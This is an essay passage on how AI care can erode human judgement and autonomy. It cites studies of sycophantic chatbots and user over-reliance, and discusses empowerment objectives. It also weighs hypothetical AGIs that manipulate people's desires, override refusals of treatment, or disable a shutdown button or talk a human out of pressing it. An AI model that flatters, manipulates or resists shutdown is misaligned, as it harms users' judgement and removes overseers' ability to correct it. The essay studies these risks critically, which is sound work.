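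Users' willingness to hand over their judgement may be the larger problem. Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality in roughly one conversation in 1,300, their values in one in 2,100 and their actions in one in 6,000. The rates were higher when people asked about relationships and other personal matters. In about one conversation in 3,900 the user strongly treated Claude as an authority, and a few addressed it as "Daddy" or "Master". Users rated the riskier conversations more favourably. The researchers could rarely see what users did afterwards, so the study mainly measures potential for harm.

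Experiments show the effect on judgement more directly. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and let them consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to answer correctly or incorrectly. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without an assistant when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant made people more confident even when it had misled them. But little was at stake in these puzzles, and people may take more care over a decision such as a mortgage.

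An AI that aims to please can weaken people's judgement without overruling them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted the flattering AI more, and would probably choose to keep it. This is a mild, present-day version of the AGI that maximises pleasant feelings.

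All of these people could still say no, so the studies do not show AI overriding anyone. Their situation was closer to that in Baltes's nursing homes than to guardianship, because they got help promptly and liked it, and some of them did less for themselves.

### Care that aims at independence

The psychologist Alison Gopnik contrasts two ideas of a parent in *The Gardener and the Carpenter* (2016). A carpenter works towards a particular product, while a gardener makes a protected place where things grow in ways nobody planned. In later writing she describes good care as helping another being pursue its own goals, which may differ from the carer's. An AGI that cared in this way would want people to manage without it where they could, and would not mind much if they used their freedom to do something it found pointless.

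Something like this is already possible on a small scale. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Access to an ordinary chatbot improved their practice results by 48 per cent, and access to an AI tutor that gave teacher-designed hints improved them by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutor did about as well as them. The change in design removed most of the damage, but even the tutor did not leave students better at mathematics on their own.

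Other researchers want to give AI a general objective of preserving people's options. The usual measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the state the world will be in afterwards:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action, S is the later state, I is the mutual information between them, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. A man who can drive to any of eight places has log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If he can only walk, and can reach two places, he has 1 bit, so an AI that maximised his empowerment would give him back his car keys.

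Cannell (2022) argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that much of what people value, even fun, can be derived from empowerment. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply a version of this idea in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* to a programming assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong rival 78 per cent of the time, and accepted more of its suggestions although it made 38 per cent fewer.

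The measure counts options whether or not anyone wants them. If the man is tired of driving and wants to get rid of his car, giving it up still lowers his empowerment by 2 bits, so the AI has a reason to talk him out of it. Death would reduce his empowerment to 0 bits, because he could no longer bring anything about. An AI that maximised empowerment would therefore resist his refusal of treatment just as firmly as the AI Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

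Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, raises a deeper objection. Empowering people means helping them get what they want, but a powerful AGI can change what they want. Someone it had brainwashed into wanting paperclips would still count as empowered if they could pursue them cleverly, with every option open. To rule this out, an objective would need to distinguish good influence, such as advice, from manipulation, and Byrnes has found no definition that does so. Penalising every change in people's desires would also forbid telling them facts, since facts change what people want. An AGI could instead be designed not to care what people end up wanting, but Byrnes doubts that it could explain anything difficult, because a good teacher has to care whether the pupil understands.

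He traces the problem to ordinary ideas about free will. People call a choice someone's own when it seems to start with them and has no earlier cause, and the better an observer can predict a person, the less that person's choices seem to be their own. An AGI that could model people in detail might find the idea of respecting their agency as empty as respecting the agency of a pile of rocks. The programming assistant gives a hint of how this could happen. It hands over control where the programmer's next move is hard to predict, so an assistant that predicted people much better would hand over control less often.

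An AGI that can predict what people want may still have reason to ask them. Zengzi had cleared his father's table for years and could probably have guessed who should have the leftovers, but he asked every time. Asking let his father decide, which a correct guess would not have done. An AGI might ask for the same reason if it valued people's part in decisions for its own sake. Byrnes would want to know how anyone could make it value that, and keep valuing it as it came to understand people better, and nobody yet has an answer.

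### The right to refuse

A right to refuse needs less theory, because nobody has to define empowerment to respect a refusal. Carl Abrams kept his car until his family had persuaded him to give it up, and the mother in San Diego kept her bathroom to herself. The rule also avoids some of the problems with the other objectives, since a person can refuse pleasure, treatment or extra options. It would not have helped Conitzer's ants, because nobody could ask them whether they wanted the antifungal.

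A right to refuse care may not protect people from an AGI that thinks their refusal is mistaken. Byrnes gives the example of a human who wants to shut an AI down. The AI could disable the button, or it could talk the human out of pressing it, in which case the human still has the right to refuse but gets no protection from it. The AGI Byrnes would most like to see makes this problem harder, since it keeps trying to persuade people when it thinks they are wrong. A father can hold out against a daughter who brings up the care home every Sunday, but he would have less chance against an adviser who never tired and knew which argument would move him. He might need a right to end the conversation as well as a right to say no.

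Courts deal with a similar problem when a carer persuades an old woman to change her will. They have no exact definition of undue influence either. They look at whether the carer kept her away from her family, whether anyone independent advised her and how rushed the change was. Rules for an AGI could similarly require a waiting period before large changes and advice from people or systems the AGI does not control, and could favor steps that people can undo. This partly answers Byrnes, because such rules limit influence without requiring an exact definition of bad influence.

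Rules that protect dependent people from their carers need somebody to apply them. A judge can set aside a will that a carer improperly influenced because the carer is weaker than the court. An AGI more capable than every court and every other adviser would follow such rules only because it chose to, and people would have to rely on its character, as a baby relies on its caregiver's.
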